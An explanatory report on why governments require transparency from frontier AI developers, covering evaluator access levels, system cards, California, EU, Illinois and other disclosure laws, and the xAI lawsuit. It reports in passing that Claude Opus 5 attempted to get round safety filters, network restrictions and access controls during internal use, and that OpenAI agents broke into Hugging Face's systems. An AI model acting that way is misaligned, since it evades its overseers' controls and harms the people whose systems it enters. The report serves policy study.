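# Why governments ask generative AI developers for transparency, and what independent evaluation can verify

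## How a language model reaches the public, and who can see what

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can then hold a conversation, write software or carry out a task on a computer. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable ones, called frontier models. These developers decide how to release a model and, within the law, what to tell others about it. Transparency means making such information available to a stated audience, which may be the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model or examines a developer's safety practices. California and the European Union now have laws that require some transparency. How much outsiders can check for themselves depends largely on what they can access inside the company.

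Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, is a convenient example to follow from beginning to end because Anthropic published a long document about it.

### From text to a finished model

Training begins with data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model discloses this much, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers the same subject. The data themselves stay with the company, and ordinary paying customers know no more about them than the rest of the public does.

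Pre-training, the first stage, uses the most computing power. As *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains, the model predicts next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, and in doing so learns the structure of language and gains general abilities. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data alone (a token is a word or a piece of one). A further stage, mid-training, adds about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and raises the length of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

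Training produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the program turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers save copies at intervals during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and each new stage starts from the last checkpoint of the previous one. The checkpoint at the end of pre-training is often called the base model, as in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). A base model continues a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

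Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic pays workers to choose between answers, test the model for safety and try to make it misbehave. It also trains the model to follow a written set of values, "Claude's constitution". Several versions of the model exist at this stage, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that Anthropic keeps for testing.

Few people outside a developer have access to these intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and developers guard them closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Outside testers usually send questions to a checkpoint on the developer's machines and do not receive a copy of it.

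### Internal use, testing and release

A developer's own staff often use a model before anyone else does, which produces logs. Anthropic monitored the internal use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain access to a service illegitimately. These turned up in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The public can see that percentage but not the logs needed to recount it, which Anthropic holds. OpenAI requires Astra-class models to pass an evaluation of their behaviour before staff may use them.

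Anthropic ran most of the formal tests of Opus 5 itself, and gave an earlier snapshot of the model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute tested the model on simulated computer networks. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. No one was defending the network, which the institute lists among the limits of the result. In a separate set of tests, on whether the model would sabotage safety research, the institute could read the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) and worked without the filters used on the public version.

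The public uses a language model through a service built around it. The service may begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words. Separate programs called classifiers check the exchange for forbidden content. When a classifier flags an exchange with Opus 5, the service either ends the conversation or passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers instead.

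One set of weights can also reach the market as two products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. When tests of that model showed a decline in how it handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the system prompt of its own website, claude.ai. Companies whose software connects directly to the model through an API do not get that prompt and have to write their own if they want similar instructions.

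A test result therefore applies to a particular version in a particular setting. Results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards, unless Anthropic states otherwise. The exceptions include tests of hacking ability, which Anthropic ran with the safeguards off, and tests of resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), which it ran on an earlier snapshot. Versions can also differ in ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received an early version of the model behind Anthropic's November 2026 release, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one customers got.

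### The system card

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. It covers the model's usefulness for chemical, biological and computer attacks, its answers to harmful requests, its honesty, its behaviour when it acts on a computer by itself, and its ordinary abilities in areas such as mathematics and medicine. It includes findings from UK AISI word for word. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report at regular intervals, which describes the overall risk from all of its models at the time. A system card covers one release and explains whether it changes that risk.

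Most readers rely mainly on the card to learn how a model did in testing. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the card. Readers can compare the card with the behaviour of the public service, but not with the checkpoints and logs that much of it is based on.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the first three terms below from software testing and adds the fourth.

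| Access | What the evaluator can use | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | How often does the model comply when someone asks for help with a fraud? |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as the probability that the model gave to each word | How likely is a harmful answer that is too rare to turn up in a thousand tries? |
| White-box | The weights and the activations (the values that the model computes as it works), with the ability to retrain it | Does a dangerous skill that the model seems to lack come back after a little further training? |
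| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs and staff | Did the training data contain the questions of a published test? |

The first three rows describe increasingly deep access to the model. The fourth covers access to everything around it, and an evaluator can have either kind of access without the other.

Black-box access also covers more than its name suggests. Customers have it, and so did UK AISI in its sabotage tests, but the institute also had an unreleased checkpoint and the raw chain of thought, with no filters. Any access beyond a customer's is privileged access, whichever row it falls in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists all three of these extras under black-box access. Unlike Casper and colleagues, it classes retraining a model on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box,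 and only full control over the retraining method as white-box. Because the label alone doesn't show what an evaluator could do, a careful report of a test lists the particulars, including how much time the evaluator had. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced the widest access on public record, the first phase of its embedded assessments, under which outside evaluators work inside the company for a period. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use": checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. One of the four groups, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards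 Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give it "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. OpenAI has considerable control over the selection, and it also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

### Evaluation, audit and investigation

A model evaluation is a test with set conditions and a scoring rule. A simple example is AA-Omniscience, which consists of factual questions on 41 topics that the model has to answer without searching the web. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of questions, so a model loses no points for abstaining. Opus 5 scored 0.49. On 100 questions, a model could get that score with 60 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 29 abstentions,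 or with 70 right, 21 wrong and 9 abstentions. A user who needs to trust each answer would much prefer the first model. Even an accurate score doesn't show this difference, so the card also gives the breakdown.

Such tests do not show how the company behaves, such as whether it acts on bad results or who may overrule its safety staff. An audit of practices examines this by comparing the company's conduct with a law, a standard or the company's own policy. The term "audit" is also used loosely. Casper and colleagues apply it to any structured evaluation of how well "models and methods" meet set criteria, and much of what they discuss is model testing.

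METR came close to examining companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information, including how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one, and the participants approved which confidential information could appear in the public report. The research group Transluce describes a narrower, six-week review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, so they will be assessing the company's testing as much as the model.

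An investigation tries to establish what happened in a particular event and why. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI (models that act on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated on site. They had two days at first, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Querying the public service would have helped the investigators little, because the evidence was in records of what OpenAI's agents had done weeks earlier.

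### Open-weight models

Everything so far concerns closed models, whose weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Most of the best-known products are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which can be downloaded.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, inspect its activations and retrain it without asking permission. This is white-box access in the table's terms. Users also decide whether to add a system prompt or filters, so safeguards that exist only in the developer's own service do not apply to copies run elsewhere.

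Downloading a model's weights does not give a researcher outside-the-box access either. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data, their internal test results and the reasons for their decisions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, therefore treats as separate questions whether a developer describes every stage of development, explains what each stage was for, and releases code that others could use to train and run the model. Some developers disclose more than most. *K2-Horizon*, for example, describes the training stages and amounts of data. But a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a downloaded model cannot tell from the weights whether the developer had found it before release.

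## Why governments ask developers to disclose

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He asked two university scientists and the president of a think tank to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out the following June. It takes no position on any bill, but much of its reasoning went into SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed three months later. The European Union's AI Act gives some of the same reasons in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a European law's articles and explain their purpose.

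### The reasons

A legislator who does not know how developers test their models cannot tell whether a new rule is necessary or what it should require. Developers hold most of that knowledge, so governments have to ask them for information before they can regulate well. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. The scores, which predate SB 53, averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of the models once people were using them.

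Bommasani and colleagues draw on older industries for evidence that a company can know far more about a danger than the authorities do. In 1954 American cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company was calling such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives. Some people who commented on their draft still thought the comparison unfair, since AI companies already publish safety reports and organize attacks on their own models to find weaknesses. The tobacco and oil cases show that such a gap in knowledge can do great damage, but not how large the gap is in AI. The tobacco case also suggests that disclosure alone is not enough, because independent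 studies had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s and the companies still kept many people in doubt for years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent parties must verify what an industry discloses.

Incident reports can reveal harms that testing before release misses. A weakness in one company's model often exists in others, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on a competitor's. Whoever finds a problem first therefore has information that others need quickly, and a duty to report gets it to them. Aviation has a similar system, in which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the regulator. Such reports also spare authorities from having to predict everything that might go wrong. However, people may not report. Compliance is low even in some mandatory schemes in medicine, and requiring too much reporting makes the serious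 cases harder to find. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms.

Publication can also make a promise enforceable in court. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to certain actions if a model becomes dangerous enough. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own framework may break no law. SB 53 changes this for the largest developers. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), they must publish a framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. But developers still write their own frameworks, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

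Other reasons for disclosure concern groups that depend on a model they did not make. According to Recital 101 of the AI Act, a business that builds a product on a model needs to understand the model because it has to answer for the product. Bommasani and colleagues argue that public agencies cannot check a purchase properly without information from the seller. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, add the example of AI hiring tools, which are already the subject of lawsuits. An employer that uses one can't judge its own legal exposure if it knows nothing about the training data.

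Writers, artists and publishers can enforce a copyright only against uses they know about. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data partly to help them enforce their rights (Recital 107). California's training-data law, AB 2013, also requires a summary, which must state, among other things, whether the data include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. This summary may not tell an illustrator whether the model Grok was trained on her drawings. She may find a dataset's source and collection period, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

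Disclosure is also meant to reward careful developers. Customers and insurers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one have no reason to favour the careful one, which pays for safety work and gains little from it. If they could see the difference, developers would compete to be safer, which Bommasani and colleagues call a "race to the top". Publication alone won't produce this competition, because if nobody checks, a careless developer can publish the same assurances as a careful one at lower cost. The argument in their report is about safety measures that developers disclose and others verify.

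### Which audience each reason supports

These reasons do not all support publication to the whole world.

| Purpose | Main audience | What that audience can do |
|---|---|---|
| Make better rules | Legislators and regulators | Decide whether current practice is adequate |
| Respond to incidents | A public authority, then other affected developers | Fix a weakness before it becomes widely known |
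| Enforce promises | Regulators, employees and the public | Compare conduct with the published promise |
| Build on or buy a model | Business customers and public agencies | Decide whether the model suits the intended use |
| Protect copyright | Rights holders, and so in practice the public | Seek payment or go to court |
| Reward careful developers | Customers, insurers and investors | Choose between companies |

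A confidential report can describe an unfixed flaw that would be reckless to publish, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two products. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards publication in many cases because governments have limited staff, and journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They would send sensitive details to an agency or a trusted auditor. The AI Act makes a similar division, in which developers publish a summary of their training data and give further information to the authorities or to companies that build on the model.

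### Trade secrets and security

The reasons above assume that a developer can reveal useful information without destroying its commercial value. xAI, the developer of Grok, disputes this in a lawsuit against AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports the company's claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. Developers spend much time and money finding good data, and a competitor that learned where they found it could skip the search.

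Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can give the rest to the government in confidence. Judge Jesus Bernal, who heard the case in a federal court in California, accepted that a training dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But he found xAI's description of its trade secrets too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. Their example weakens the claim that this law is ruinous, but it is less effective against the general objection, because AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. A law requiring enough detail for the illustrator to learn whether her drawings were in the data would also reveal much more to xAI's competitors.

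xAI has a further argument about property. In its motion to the court, xAI claims that the law violates the Takings Clause of the Constitution, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. Mondaq considers this worth watching, partly because AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before the law existed, when they had no warning that they would have to describe the data.

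SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, along with details that would endanger public safety or help someone attack a company's computers. The law firm Steptoe explains that developers must justify each redaction. Readers who see only the redacted version cannot check whether a claimed secret is real, and ZwillGen warns that too many redactions could make the disclosures useless.

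The danger of helping attackers is more an objection to publication than to disclosure in general. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a company can say publicly that its model has a certain kind of weakness, especially if other models are known to share it, but should give the exact method of attack first to those who can fix it. They cite computer security, where hiding flaws has not made systems safe. The comparison works best for flaws that someone can fix. A finding that a model with public weights can help make a weapon is harder to handle, because the developer can't recall the copies.

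### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California's AB 2013 compels it to speak, and that the state is targeting training data to indirectly influence its models' output. California answers that it is informing consumers, and the two sides dispute whether that is a good enough reason to compel disclosure.

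How strong the reason for a disclosure law must be depends on which test a court applies. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and does not unduly burden the speaker. This test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), and Bommasani and colleagues had advised legislators to write disclosure laws that would meet it. The stricter *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

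Bernal chose the stricter test in March 2026 and still refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasons at length. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. For instance, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. He also found nothing in the law's wording meant to influence what models say. But he was ruling on emergency relief, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Later evidence might show that summaries are of little use for important decisions, and consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a sufficient interest.

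xAI appealed. In July California told the appeals court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the law, asked the judges to apply a more relaxed test to accurate information about commercial products. The hearing took place on 18 November. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision.

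In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the case is worth following even though the law is modest. The arguments could matter more for a law like SB 53. When a company collected its data is a matter of fact, but an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion about the future, so a court may hesitate to call it uncontroversial.

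### Cost, paperwork and weak substitutes

Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to be inexpensive because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. This is plausible for test results, but much less so for AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025), Mullin welcomed a delay to the bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because he saw the bill as a threat to small developers. When legislators took it up again, he argued in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the information often does not exist and that nobody can realistically obtain it. His objection is strong against requiring a complete list of works, but does not apply to a summary of sources.

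SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general thresholds based on a company's size, because a fairly small company, such as DeepSeek in China, can build an influential and possibly dangerous model. The exemption may be right for competition, but a company's revenue is a poor indicator of what its model can do.

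Some critics worry less about the cost of disclosure than about whether anyone will read the documents and act on them. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own, so enforcement depends on whether California's attorney general chooses to use the state's general unfair competition law. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, and Bommasani and colleagues note that many reported nothing. They recommend settling in advance who will analyse the information and what decisions will depend on it. This is sensible advice, but a legislature can easily pass the disclosure requirement and postpone those decisions.

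A more political objection is that disclosure takes the place of rules that would make companies behave differently, which some scholars call "transparency washing". On this view, legislators can claim to have acted and companies can claim to be open, while the models remain as dangerous as before. Bommasani and colleagues agree that transparency by itself neither prevents harm nor compensates anyone for it, but they reply that public information helps journalists, researchers and governments hold companies to account. That is a good reason to have disclosure, but it doesn't address the concern that legislators will require nothing more.

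### Why SB 53 passed after the veto of SB 1047

California's experience with SB 1047 gives the critics some support. The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols ready before training began, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to undergo annual audits by independent assessors. Opponents called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted an approach based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

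SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements on training, shutdown and audits. It gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Its fines are also much smaller than those in SB 1047, which could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly describes the approach as "very light-touch".

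The shorter list of duties removed much of what opponents had attacked. It probably also helped that disclosure didn't require legislators to agree on how dangerous AI was. Among the experts whose views Bommasani and colleagues summarize, some thought society-wide harm was decades away, and others thought it could come within months. People on both sides could support a law that would produce more evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. Several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and the advice came from a group that Newsom had set up.

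Bommasani and colleagues had recommended more than disclosure, though. Third-party assessment was a large part of their approach, which they called "trust but verify". SB 53 left most of that verification for later. It requires a developer to describe the role of any outside evaluators but does not require it to use them. The law does protect employees who report dangers, which gives the state one source of information that the company does not control.

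Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, while critics feared that it would burden developers and slow innovation. The White House opposed burdensome state rules in general, and its AI Action Plan threatened action against states that adopted them, according to Steptoe. This opposition has a real basis, since each state can require a different report about the same model. When Newsom signed SB 53, a New York bill still demanded incident reports within 72 hours. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted states to avoid duplicate requirements, but by coordinating their rules rather than doing without them.

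### The turn to outside checks in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face that July was one of several attacks by AI agents on business and government websites during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Such incidents are a problem for laws that rely on disclosure, because a developer can only report what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues had warned a year earlier that developers alone do not fully understand the technology or its risks, and that outsiders would find things the companies had missed.

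Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation after the attacks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November whether the most advanced developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation.

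The attacks added to existing support for testing models before release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic state assembly member behind both laws, says legislators had been moving towards such testing for several years. In a survey in the spring of 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models.

In September, OpenAI also backed a federal requirement for independent audits, part of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also require developers to publish reports and disclose incidents. OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued for national rules, saying that dangerous abilities will not stay within a few laboratories. That gives a company a reason to want a law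 that also binds its competitors. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS that developers probably would not do enough unless the government took the lead.

Legislators who require audits will again face a version of the paperwork objection. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies may test their models only to reassure the public, and believes strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, is less confident. He and his colleagues found that organizations tend to do the minimum when they carry out assessments only because the law requires them. This makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

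## What must be disclosed, to whom, and who checks it

In December 2026, the main disclosure laws that apply to a developer offering a frontier model in both Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and AB 2013. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission supervises developers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code.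 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the AI Office's template, the developer must name large public datasets and list the internet domains from which it took the most content. For most developers, this means the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Developers have to disclose much less about licensed data, mainly whether they have licences and what kinds of content those cover. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but still have to publish this summary.

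The AI Office can also ask for technical documentation that gives more detail on where the data came from and how the developer selected them. It may check whether a summary meets the requirements, but under Recital 108 it does not review the training data work by work for copyright breaches.

California's AB 2013 applies to developers of any size. Since 1 January 2026, it has required them to document the training data for generative AI released since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in the state, according to the opening digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Developers post the documentation on their own websites. Besides the copyright and licensing details described earlier, it covers the approximate number of data points, whether the data include personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. No agency receives or approves the documentation,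 and the law does not provide for an independent check.

### Computing power

Legislators use computing power mainly to decide which models a law covers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The technical documentation must also state how much computing power and energy the training used, but the public has no right to see this documentation.

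SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning and other training the developer adds later. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not require developers to publish the total. Each developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and one that wrongly decided it was exempt would not have to show anyone its calculation.

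The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

### Capabilities and test results

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe particular tests. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by including this information in a system card.

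Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The public therefore learns least about a model while the developer is still testing it, often with fewer safeguards. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that legislators should therefore pay more attention to unreleased models, since developers will probably use their most capable models internally first.

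The EU asks developers for more, but most of what they disclose goes to the regulator. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model before release. They must also use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

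The US government asks for information as a customer under Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025. Federal agencies that buy large language models must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report problems. They may ask for more about training and testing where the use calls for it. The memorandum implements an executive order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", so it mainly addresses biased or inaccurate answers rather than catastrophic risk, and it sets no computing threshold. The purchasing agency reviews what it receives, but the memorandum does not require an independent test.

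### Safety plans

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do if so, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. But the statute lets the company set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and does not require an outside party to confirm that it follows the framework.

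New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and Illinois is the first state to require this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing and keeping the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

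Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' own documents. The change is real, but a compliance audit only checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. Illinois will learn more reliably whether companies keep their promises, but somewhat less about whether those promises are good enough.

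Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, since the laws share much of their wording but subject developers to different agencies, deadlines and audit rules.

In Europe, the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of adopting it. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office can question a developer about the framework, but the Code does not require a yearly outside audit of the company.

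The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, is still a bill. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. Huo (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A signatory could therefore break its commitment to hire an auditor without breaking the law. California's new laws on evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with standards and a registry.

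### Incidents

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the law does not give it a right to inspect the model. Starting on 1 January 2027, it will publish a yearly report that anonymizes and combines the incidents.

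New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reports. In Illinois, the reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California could eventually accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Under the Code, an initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission can follow up with questions or its own evaluation.

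### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China relies more on checks before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, generative AI services that can influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content. When officials inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, scale and types of its training data. The authorities get far more of this information than the public does.

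South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, again with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The UK has no equivalent law. UK AISI, an expert public evaluator, tests models before release with developers' agreement, but it has no general power to demand access.

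The table sets out the main binding rules.

| What is disclosed | Rule, and status in December 2026 | Recipient | Threshold | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | AI Act, Article 53: in force | Public; more to the AI Office on request | Any general-purpose model | Commission may investigate |
| Training data | AB 2013: in force | Public | None; generative AI offered to Californians | None required |
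| Computing power | AI Act: in force | AI Office | Notice at 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Commission may ask for records |
| Test results | AI Act, Article 55, and the Code: in force | AI Office | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; Commission may test |
| Test results | SB 53: in force | Public; state emergency office for internal use | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; large developers for risk results | None required |
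| Test results | M-26-04: in force | Purchasing agency | None; federal purchases of language models | None required |
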